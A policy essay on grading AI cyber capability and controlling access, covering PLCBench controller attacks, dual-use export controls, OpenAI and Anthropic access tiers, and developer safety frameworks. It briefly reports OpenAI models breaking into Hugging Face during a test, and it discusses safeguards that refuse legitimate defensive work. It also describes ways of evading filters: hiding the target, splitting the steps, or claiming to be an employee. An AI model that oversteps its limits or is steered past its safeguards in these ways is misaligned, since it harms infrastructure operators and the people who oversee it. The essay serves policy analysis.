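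CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* found that every wind and solar farm affected by the Polish attacks had a remote-access device that was open to the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. Much of the equipment behind it still had default passwords. Some controllers could check that new software was genuine, but none of them had this feature switched on.

The attacker damaged equipment at these farms and cut their communication with the distributor, but the farms kept generating electricity. Losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At the larger heating plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, the attacker had obtained privileged accounts and tried to destroy data across the network, but the plant's security software detected and blocked the attempt. CERT Polska was investigating sites the attacker had already entered,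 so its findings don't show how many other Polish sites are equally weak.

The best-known example in health care is an older one from February 2024, when criminals used a stolen login to enter the network of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims and payments. The chief executive of its parent company told Congress that the login page did not require a second proof of identity. The attack disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country. One company's failure in 2024 is poor evidence of how well hospitals are protected now, so the late-trigger error is harder to estimate for health care than for water.

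The evidence supports the assumption that many important systems are easy to enter, but not that each entry causes a large loss. The intrusions did not cut off customers' water in Aliquippa or their heat in Poland. If the average loss at a plant in the example were $500,000 instead of $5 million, Model A would add only $8 million a year with the original passwords, and the late trigger would matter much less.

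Governments could track these conditions. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) recommended that CISA assess, at least every one to two years, how frontier AI affects the ten most vulnerable "national critical functions", meaning services the country depends on. Even a yearly assessment might be too slow, because at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year.

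### Whether hacking skill carries over to industrial equipment

A capability grade can also be wrong about industrial plants because skill with one kind of software may not carry over to their equipment. An attacker who has reached a controller still has to find out how to communicate with it, which of its stored values affect the machinery, and how to do damage before the plant's automatic protections respond.

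*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this part of an attack by connecting real controllers from four manufacturers to simulated industrial processes, such as heating a liquid or filling a set of tanks. Each AI agent received a description of the process, a harmful goal and network access to one controller, but not the controller's protocol or a map of its stored values. The agent had an hour and up to 100 actions. It succeeded only if it kept the process in the specified dangerous state for 30 seconds.

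The agents succeeded 75 times in 240 runs across five models. GPT-5.5 had 38 of those successes in 48 runs, while the other four models had between 5 and 15 each. The results also varied greatly by controller.

| Controller | Runs in which any model read usable data (of 60) | GPT-5.5's successful attacks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7-300 | 60 | 12 |
| Schneider M241 | 58 | 11 |
| Beckhoff CX2030 | 12 | 9 |
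| Mitsubishi R08CPU | 12 | 6 |

These results are some evidence that hacking skill carries over from company networks to controllers. GPT-5.5 had been among the strongest models in AISI's tests on simulated company networks, and it was also the best at attacking controllers. It succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process.

A single score for hacking skill wouldn't have predicted the differences between controllers. GPT-5.5 was half as successful on the Mitsubishi controller as on the Siemens one. On the Beckhoff controller, every agent recognised the service it needed, but most never read any data from it. Zhou and colleagues can't separate the effect of the controller from that of its protocol, because each combination of hardware and protocol appeared only once.

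Knowledge of the physical process mattered too. In 137 runs, the agent changed a value that the process used, but 62 of those runs still failed to reach the goal. In the heating task, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C, but a safety system forced cooling above 135°C. An agent can know how to write a browser exploit without knowing how to hold a temperature within that range. When Zhou and colleagues let the agents see more of what was happening inside the process, the share of runs with a changed value that reached the goal rose from 44% to 64%.

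A capability grade can overstate the danger to plants, because a model that writes excellent browser exploits may be little help to someone attacking an unfamiliar controller. It can also understate the danger if a model is poor at exploits but good at industrial protocols. PLCBench's tests started with the agent already on the network and included no defenders, so they can't show how often either kind of model would complete a real attack.

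The results also affect the estimate of losses. So far, many intruders have reached industrial equipment without causing much harm, perhaps partly because they didn't know how. If a model supplies that knowledge, the loss per success will rise even if the success rate doesn't. With the original passwords, doubling the loss from each attack that uses Model A would raise the model's added harm from $80 million to $180 million, as would doubling the number of attempts.

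### What a target-based grade misses

Target-based grading can also err, because a model may have a dangerous general skill that nobody has yet tried on a listed target. If testers had seen the model break into only a games console, a strict target-based grade would be low, even if the same skill could break into a hospital's computers. Target-based grading could likewise underrate an attack like NotPetya, which started from an accounting program.

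The Polish attack shows how hard it is to list the relevant targets in advance. Someone planning a test of the heating plant would probably have started with its internet connection or its office network. CERT Polska's investigators first suspected that someone had exposed the controller to the internet by accident, and found the mobile network only after ruling that out. The wind farm mattered little to the national grid, so a grader might have left it off the list, but it gave the attacker a way into the system that heats the homes of 50,000 people.

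An attacker may not have a listed target in mind. In Monterrey, after a break-in to the office network using ordinary techniques, the model pointed the intruder towards the water system. A tester who saw only the break-in would have had no reason to record an attack on critical infrastructure.

This error can be large. In the invented example, each model adds $10 million of harm at the plants after they improve their passwords. A target-based grader that lists only plants will give both models the same low grade, even though Model B's attacks on firms make its total harm eleven times Model A's.

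## The dual-use objection

To fix a software flaw, someone first has to find it and show that it matters. An attacker does the same work. A defender who suspects that a program mishandles long file names may write an exploit to prove that the mistake lets an attacker take control of the computer. Without that proof, a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read might ignore this one. An attacker could use the same exploit unchanged. The defender and the attacker differ only in what they do next and in whether the system's owner has agreed to it.

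A serious objection to capability-based grading is that cyber skills can be dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. A threshold based on the ability to find and exploit flaws will class the best defensive tools as the most hazardous. If the grade then determines who may use a model, the developer will withhold it from defenders because it has the skill they need.

For example, the skill that put GPT-6 Cyber in OpenAI's top tier, Critical, also produced patches for software flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays press reports that the model found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. In the Linux search described earlier, OpenAI also prepared patches for the 948 flaws, and the whole effort cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

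AI developers accept the objection's premise. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, and that no system could guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely harming defensive work.

The overlap varies by stage of an attack. It is almost complete for finding a flaw and writing an exploit. It is smaller for evading a security team, although companies hire testers to practise this, and very small for destroying a hospital's backups. The objection therefore applies most strongly to thresholds based on zero-days, such as one of OpenAI's two routes to Critical, and less to thresholds that require a complete attack.

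### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments met the same problem when they tried to control the trade in surveillance software. Countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that the Arab Spring revealed how repressive governments used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other members to add "intrusion software" to the control list. Sellers could still export it, but they would need a government licence.

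To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that the program ran instructions from outside. Members controlled the products used to generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, apparently so that researchers could still exchange samples.

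Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that the definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its uses. The technique, changing a program's normal execution path, is routine in software engineering. Engineers do it with Microsoft's Detours library to patch, monitor and debug programs. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself the same way. The controls would also have covered tools that generate exploits automatically, which researchers use to work out which flaws are most urgent to fix.

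The protest grew when BIS (2015), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, proposed rules to carry out the 2013 decision. According to Hinck, companies would have needed licences to export commercial products for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). A researcher might have needed a licence to send any exploit abroad or share it with a foreign national. The proposal had no exception for security research.

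Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update* describes a case that commenters raised with the bureau, in which a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's software but is not allowed to tell the company immediately. According to the Internet Governance Project, Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, said the definition included the basic components of all vulnerability research.

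The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal and tried to change the international wording instead. Any change needed the agreement of all 41 members, and in December 2016 they refused the main American requests, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*. A year later they agreed to three changes:

- The control on software would cover products designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, where it had previously covered anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
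- Software that only installs updates authorised by a system's owner would be exempt.
- Technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident would be exempt, although governments could still check that exporters were complying.

BIS carried out these decisions in an interim rule of 2021, which also created a licence exception for cybersecurity exports.

The members kept their definition of the technique and exempted its use for some purposes. Bratus and colleagues had proposed controlling "exfiltration" instead, which means sending data out of a computer without the informed permission of its owner or user. This is close to an outcome-based threshold, because exfiltration is what harms dissidents. It would also have left Detours and BlackICE uncontrolled. But it suited only one kind of harm, since a program can wipe a power company's computers without sending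 any data out.

The 2015 proposal is more a warning about access rules than about grades, because it would have stopped researchers from sharing their work until they had a licence. A severity grade restricts nobody until the developer attaches a rule to it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also watch how people use it and withdraw access, which a government can't do with a program that has already left the country.

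### Whether grading by target avoids the problem

The Frontier Model Forum says outcome-based thresholds are meant to accommodate dual use. The developer tests whether the model could enable a harmful scenario, such as someone shutting down a hospital, in a way that other tools could not. Finding a flaw in a browser therefore does not count as hazardous in itself.

This better describes what the developer fears, but it doesn't separate attackers from defenders. A hospital's security team may want to rehearse the same shutdown to see whether its defences would stop it.

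A developer could try to refuse only requests aimed at critical targets, but requests often don't show what the target is. If a user asks a model to find a flaw in the source code of a remote-access program, nothing in the code shows whether he plans to use the flaw against a hospital, a shop or his own test machine. An attacker can also disguise an attack on a utility by removing its name from a configuration file, asking for each step in a separate conversation, or claiming to work there.

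Refusing everything that looks like an attack on a utility would also harm the utilities, because the people who defend them have to test them. After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, and technical help. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), state and utility teams used this support to review code and system settings, develop patches and confirm the fixes while the water kept running. A filter that blocked work on water systems would have blocked these repairs.

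Scenarios can still guide which uses a developer monitors or refuses, even if the developer recognises the target only some of the time. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a month about industrial controllers, and ten of them come from attackers. A filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate requests. Refusing every flagged request would stop nine attacks but interrupt about 500 legitimate jobs. That may be worthwhile if each attack could cut off a city's water, but not if the worst outcome is a defaced website.

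The target therefore helps the developer decide how many false alarms to accept. It can also affect whether the developer refuses a request or lets it proceed while staff check the account. Letting it proceed disrupts defenders' work less, but the check may come too late if an attack takes only minutes.

### Separating the grade from permission

The best answer to the dual-use objection is to separate grading from access. The grade measures how hazardous the model would be without safeguards, and an access rule specifies who may use which of its abilities.

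A high grade can be correct for a defensive tool, because the tool is still dangerous if someone steals a defender's login or if the model acts outside its instructions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a developer lowered the grade because defenders might benefit, it would have less reason to guard against either risk. It would also have to predict whether defenders would use the model and fix the flaws it found, which it can't know before release.

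The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6-Cyber shows that two models with the same grade can differ widely in what they are permitted to do for users. OpenAI rated both this model and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often each would respond to advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

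OpenAI controls access to these abilities through Daybreak, the trusted access programme it first planned in December 2025. The programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models, for developing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal undertakings. Since September, people with individual accounts have also had to log in with a hardware security key. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

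The table shows how access to some of the models stood at the end of November 2026, according to OpenAI.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
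| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A model's grade still affects permission to use it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy plan from April, calls for stronger vetting for more powerful or more permissive models. Defenders can still get access to Astra under a Critical grade, but approval is harder to get.

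Anthropic began with a much narrower group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that similar abilities would soon spread to developers who might not handle them safely. Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It justified the restriction by what the model could do and did not cite a tier, so a developer can evidently decide who gets access without referring to a grade.

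A later announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise because the same skill has helpful and destructive uses. Anthropic then released a similar model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, which blocked dual-use cyber work.

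In August, Anthropic tried another approach, giving defenders the results of the model's work without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a description of an unfixed flaw is useful to an attacker too.

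Since October, Anthropic has offered three tiers of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the first covers defensive work such as responding to incidents, and the second adds authorised penetration testing. The third has the fewest restrictions and, unlike the first two, is defined by the target rather than the activity. It is for organisations authorised to test safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and Anthropic vets them together with the US government. The target still matters here, but it leads to more permission for a few users with a good reason instead of a refusal for everyone.

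### What the safeguards cost defenders

When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical grade, it warned that its safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive work and sometimes tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that another program has started through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

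Models before Astra caused this trouble too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI has not published the share of legitimate work that its safeguards interrupt. Sol's 1.5% completion rate doesn't measure that share, because the test used only the riskiest kinds of request.

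The same test suggests that Daybreak Blue does little for people who need exploits. With Blue access, Sol completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests, because OpenAI had removed the external filters but the model itself still refused. In September, OpenAI said that Blue users would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities after a first group of testers did, but at the end of November, Blue approval alone still left them under the standard safeguards.

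Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. This excludes independent researchers from Red, and they were also among those most worried by the Wassenaar controls. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails. The size of that disadvantage depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. The complaint is strongest for work that an open-weight model can already do, because the restriction then slows only the people who follow the rules.

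OpenAI acknowledged in its April plan that many small hospitals and water utilities lack the capacity to operate a frontier model at all, and proposed to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with water and electricity operators among the first due to receive it. This money is more useful to a town's water plant than a higher access tier would be, provided it also pays for someone to act on the results.

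### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Individual cases show the benefits most clearly. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it, and the maintainers have fixed it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could have combined to escape one of the engine's protective layers, and Google has issued a fix.

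The totals are large but harder to interpret. CNA reports that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of them were rated critical or high severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that developers had released over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the total. The figures come from a survey of 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

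VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, gives a less favourable count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of the 37,966 Anthropic findings it examined, only 217 were marked as fixed, while 1,654 were duplicates. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service.

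The two counts probably differ partly because a company that scans its own products can assign staff to fix them, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. VulnCheck's count may also omit fixes that nobody has marked. Even so, in both counts, far more vulnerabilities were found than fixed. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* acknowledges that vulnerability reports alone protect no one.

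An unfixed flaw becomes more dangerous as other models improve, because someone else may find it. Anthropic gave this reason for its decision to wait 30 days instead of 90 before making a serious flaw public, starting in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). For flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, Anthropic will instead agree on a timetable with the supplier.

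This delay matters most in operational technology. A browser can update itself overnight, but installing new software on a controller may mean stopping the plant, and some equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues fixes. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw on their own. The chance that they find it before the owner fixes it is 5% if the fix takes one month and about 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴) if it takes two years.

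These delays matter to the dispute over how widely to share the models. In its April plan, OpenAI argued for wide access because attackers will not wait, existing models already help them, and advanced abilities will almost certainly spread around the world. It criticised limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". The plan names no company, but the description fits Anthropic's release that month. Anthropic argued that a narrow release gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Both companies sell access to their models. Their practices have since converged, with Anthropic widening its programme and OpenAI giving GPT-6 Cyber to only a small group.

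A head start of a few months lets the makers of browsers and cloud services find and fix flaws before attackers catch up. It does much less for a water plant that will take years to install a fix. Wide access wouldn't solve that problem either, since the plant's operator would learn about more flaws without repairing them any faster. Many plant operators would gain more from changing default passwords and taking their controllers off the public internet, neither of which requires a frontier model.

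## Combining the two in tiered thresholds

A developer that grades a model both by target and by capability gets two results, but its safeguards usually depend on a single tier. The tier is obvious when the results agree, but the developer needs a rule for cases where they conflict or where it has run only one of the tests.

### Four rules and three models

One hypothetical model, the utility model, can break into weakly protected water and power plants and disrupt them, but it fails against anything hardened. A second, the software model, can break hardened browsers and operating systems, but nobody has tested it on a utility. A third, the all-round model, can disrupt weakly protected plants and break hardened software.

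Suppose a model passes the target test if it gives an attacker substantial help, beyond what existing tools offer, in disrupting a critical service. It passes the capability test if it can break hardened systems. A developer could place a model in the top tier only if it passes both tests, or if it passes either one. It could also run the capability test first and run the target test only on models that pass. Or it could place each model on a grid, with one test on each axis, and assign a tier to each cell. In the table, the grid has a middle tier for models that have passed only one test.

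| Rule | Utility model | Software model | All-round model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require both | Lower | Lower, unless it passes a test on utilities | Top |
| Accept either | Top | Top | Top |
| Capability gate, then targets | Lower, with no study of targets | Undecided during the study, then lower or top | Top |
| Grid | Middle | Middle, or top if it passes a test on utilities | Top |

A threshold that requires both the target and the capability criterion errs by grading models too low. The utility model stays in the lower tier although it can cut off a town's water, and the software model stays there only because a test is missing. OpenAI's zero-day route to Critical also requires both if read literally, because the systems must be hardened and critical. But requiring both produces few false alarms, so it suits a drastic response such as halting development.

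A rule that accepts either criterion grades some models too high. It catches all three models but gives them the same grade, even though in the earlier invented example, the model that could attack only weak plants added less than half as much harm as the one that could also attack hardened firms. The top tier would also fill up quickly, because many utilities are easy to break into and a model could qualify by giving beginners a moderate amount of help.

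Once the developer has finished its studies, the gate gives the same grades as requiring both. The two approaches differ in the amount of work and in what happens while a study is under way. The gate gets the utility model wrong because that model never passes the gate, so nobody studies what the model could do to a water plant. The developer can reduce this error by lowering the gate until it requires less skill than an attack on the worst-protected target that matters, but more models will then need the expensive study.

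The grid makes the fewest errors because it keeps both results. The developer can respond to the utility model by monitoring requests about industrial controllers and warning utilities, and to the software model by restricting exploit development. But the developer has to run both kinds of test on every model. If it needs a single ranking, it must also decide whether the utility model is more hazardous than the software model, and the answer may change when plants improve their passwords. Putting both models in a middle tier avoids that decision but hides the difference between them from anyone who sees only the tier.

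### Infrastructure at High, hardened targets at Critical

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's document, comes closest to a grid. It has four cyber tiers. A Low model can help someone gather public information about security threats, and a Medium one can help an unskilled person with simple phishing or planning an attack. A High model meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, "including on critical infrastructure".

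A model qualifies as Critical if it meaningfully helps an unskilled person identify and exploit "major vulnerabilities", or if it enables a well-resourced expert to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. The definition does not mention infrastructure.

The utility model would reach High if it helped fairly unskilled people do serious damage. The definition includes zero-day exploits and complex malware only as examples. The software model could reach Critical without being tested on any utility if an expert could use it for a new kind of attack. Both models would therefore get a high grade, which is an improvement on requiring both a dangerous target and an advanced capability.

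The ranking between the two tiers is harder to defend. A model that helped people of moderate skill black out a city by known methods could be rated only High, while one that helped an expert break into a single hardened company could be rated Critical. The phrase "major vulnerabilities" might correct this, because a default password on an exposed controller can score near the top of the CVSS scale, but Microsoft doesn't say whether such a password would count as a major vulnerability.

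The boundary between Medium and High matters more in practice than the one between High and Critical. Microsoft can deploy a Medium model under its ordinary rules, but High and Critical models need further review and safeguards before deployment. High and Critical differ mainly in how well Microsoft must protect the model from theft.

Before applying these tiers, Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general tests of reasoning, mathematics, spatial understanding, long documents, planning and software engineering. It assesses cyber ability in depth only if a model shows frontier performance. None of these tests measures knowledge of industrial equipment, so a utility model with mediocre general scores might never get a cyber grade. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early sign for now, but intends to screen more directly for dangerous abilities as tests improve.

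### Starting from a catastrophe

Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent. But the first two cyber outcomes in the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 list, breaching a well-protected company network and exploiting critical zero-days, were demonstrations of skill.

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds a harm requirement to both outcomes. The first is now an easier or cheaper cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". The victim needs only the security typical for its kind of system, whereas the old wording required best practice. The second outcome still involves zero-days in popular software, but they must lead to the same scale of harm. In Meta's accompanying scenario, a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find the flaws.

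The word "typical" matters for the utility model. A break-in at a small water plant, which could not have counted under the old wording, can count under the new one if such plants typically leave controllers on the internet with default passwords and the harm is large enough. Meta gives no number for either large-scale casualties or significant loss.

To grade a model, Meta works out how an attacker might bring about each outcome and asks whether the model could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. A model that could not is rated "moderate or lower". A model is High if releasing it could contribute. It is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute, or if its release would make a scenario possible for the first time and Meta could not reduce the risk. The step from High to Critical therefore depends on when the danger begins and whether Meta can contain it, not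 on a harder task or a more important target.

The cyber tests begin with a capability gate made of simple challenges, each with one target, few defences and a short route to success. Meta scores them by "pass@10", the chance that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that scores below 75% in every category stays at "moderate or lower". The gate has to be low to catch the utility model, and it is, since a score of 75% requires only about a 13% chance of success per attempt and reaching it in one category is enough to trigger the next stage.

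Meta uses more realistic tests beyond the gate. Its example of a High result for the first outcome is a complete attack on a company-sized network that sets off no alarms from standard defences. Its example for the second is a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

The definition and the test therefore lead to different grades for the utility model. It might do serious harm at a typical water plant, which fits the definition, but it would probably fail on the company network and be graded "moderate or lower". Meta offers these tests only as examples, so it could add a test on a poorly protected plant without rewriting the framework.

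Meta also rates each form of release separately. For a model that people can download, it tests what further training could add, so the same model could be rated High as a download and "moderate or lower" when it runs only on Meta's servers.

### A level set by expected harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level. A model reaches it by providing enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In theory this is the best way to combine the two approaches, because expected harm depends on both the target and the model's skill, as the earlier formula shows. All three models would fall on one scale and the developer wouldn't need a rule for conflicting results, but it would need to estimate the harm.

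Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company's researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on infrastructure. They divided each attack into seven phases, asked one or two experts what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of the work AI might automate. For example, if reconnaissance had cost $400,000 and a model could do half of it, the attacker would save up to $200,000.

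This method takes real victims into account, but a cost estimate from only one or two experts is weakly supported. Famous attacks may also be a poor basis for assessing the utility model, whose danger comes from many small intrusions by people with little skill.

The tests measure skill. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, each covering one difficult step of an attack, while earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. Experts reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the cyber level. Readers can see the scores, but experts have to judge what they imply about severe harm.

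In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches one gets a risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm. In an update to Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company writes that the levels apply "in certain domains". One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models stealthy and aware enough of their situation that they might undermine human control. There is no tracked level for cyber, though the framework allows more levels to be added.

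Google DeepMind has only an "alert threshold" below its cyber level, and Gemini 3 Pro crossed it. Crossing it means a model may reach the full level before the next assessment. The alert gives earlier notice of the same severe harm, whereas a tracked level would cover a smaller harm. The utility model might cause damage every year without approaching severe harm, so it might never trigger the alert.

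A tracked level for cyber would close that gap, but someone would have to decide where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the AI governance research group GovAI, criticises the company for not explaining this distinction in its level for weapons. A dollar range or number of casualties would make the boundary clearer, though the estimates would still be rough.

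The table applies the three companies' current wordings to the three models.

| Framework | Utility model | Software model | All-round model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | High, if it helps people of low to medium skill do serious damage | Critical, if it helps experts carry out new attacks on hardened targets | Critical, on the same condition |
| Meta, version 2 | At least High by the definition, but probably "moderate or lower" by the example tests | At least High, if the flaws could cause mass casualties or large losses | At least High, on the same condition |
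| Google DeepMind | Below the cyber level, unless the added harm is severe | Depends on the estimate of harm | Depends on the estimate of harm, but the likeliest to qualify |

### A capability threshold, then a release threshold

In its 2025 report on thresholds, the Forum describes a sequence that most of its members' frameworks share. The developer first asks whether a model has abilities that could enable extreme harm if there were no safeguards. The Forum calls this level of ability an "enabling capability threshold". If the model has crossed it, the developer then asks whether the safeguards make further training or release acceptable.

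Developers can use information about targets when they answer the second question. The Forum says the answer should account for society's resilience as well as the model's abilities and safeguards. For a model that has already crossed the capability threshold, a developer could ask how many water plants have exposed controllers and delay release until utilities have fixed the worst of them. Unlike the capability gate, this sequence doesn't change the model's grade. But it has the same weakness as the gate, because a developer may never reach the second question for the utility model.

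The answer also depends on the developer's baseline. A fixed baseline is the risk at a set date, while a marginal one is what people can already do using other models. Suppose 2% of attacks on small plants succeed, and each of five successive models raises that by two percentage points. A developer that allowed an increase of up to three points over the best existing model would approve all five, and the success rate would reach 12%, a gradual increase the Forum calls "risk creep". If it allowed the same increase over the original 2%, it would approve the first model and reject the second.

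A fixed baseline also has a drawback, since it might lead a careful company to withhold a model that adds nothing to what its rivals have already released. Google DeepMind uses both baselines. It defines its cyber level against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, it can consider similar models with weaker safeguards.

### A precedent in industrial security

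IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, already gives engineers a way to combine consequence with the attacker's ability. A plant's owner divides the equipment into zones, which are groups of devices with similar security needs. The owner then sets a target security level for each zone, based on the worst harm an attack on it could do and on threats and weaknesses. A zone that controls chlorine dosing will usually need more protection than one that records electricity use.

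The four levels don't refer to harm. They describe the attacker that the zone should be able to resist.

| Security level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

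The consequences of an attack therefore largely determine how much protection a zone needs, and the attacker's skill and resources define that protection. The standard also distinguishes the owner's target level from the level the zone has achieved.

An AI developer could adapt this by asking what kind of attacker a person becomes with the model's help. A class of targets is newly exposed if:

attacker's level without the model ≤ level the targets have achieved < attacker's level with the model

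The model's tier would then depend on the worst consequence among the newly exposed classes. If water plants are at level 1 and the utility model turns a beginner into a level 2 attacker, the plants are exposed and the model gets a high tier. If the plants improve to level 2, the model's tier falls. This lets the grade change with the defences and avoids the late trigger of a threshold based only on hardened targets.

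The analogy fits the software model poorly. The model matches no row, because it has the sophisticated means of levels 3 and 4 but perhaps not their industrial skills. The standard assumes that an attacker's means, skills, resources and motivation rise together, but AI can raise one without the others. A teenager with little motivation and a few hundred dollars might now have sophisticated means. An owner who chose level 2 because only weakly motivated outsiders were likely to attack may need to reconsider, even though the plant and the people interested in it haven't changed.

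The developer also knows much less than the owner. An owner can inspect one plant and record which level each zone has achieved, but a developer would need this information for thousands of plants it has never seen. Setting the tiers by the average plant would miss the weakest ones, while setting them by the weakest would put almost any competent model in a high tier. Words such as "sophisticated" and "moderate" are no easier to test than "hardened".

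AI companies already use similar logic to protect their models from theft, and they don't have this problem there because they own what they are protecting. For a model that reaches its cyber level, Google DeepMind recommends security meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, based on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Google DeepMind acknowledges that states might want to steal such a model, but it thinks automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so it doesn't think stronger security would justify the harm to innovation. Microsoft likewise requires protection against most cybercrime groups for a model rated High and stronger measures for one rated Critical.

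### Tests for every tier

A tiered scheme needs a test for each tier. Meta publishes example pass marks for High in cyber but none for Critical. Microsoft describes its tiers only in words and says this gives it flexibility while assessment methods are still developing. This makes its tiers easier to keep but harder for outsiders to check.

For the utility model, a developer needs a test on badly protected industrial equipment. PLCBench, described earlier, covers the last part of an attack on such equipment. A fuller test would start outside the plant and include the ordinary mistakes that attackers exploit, such as default passwords and exposed remote access.

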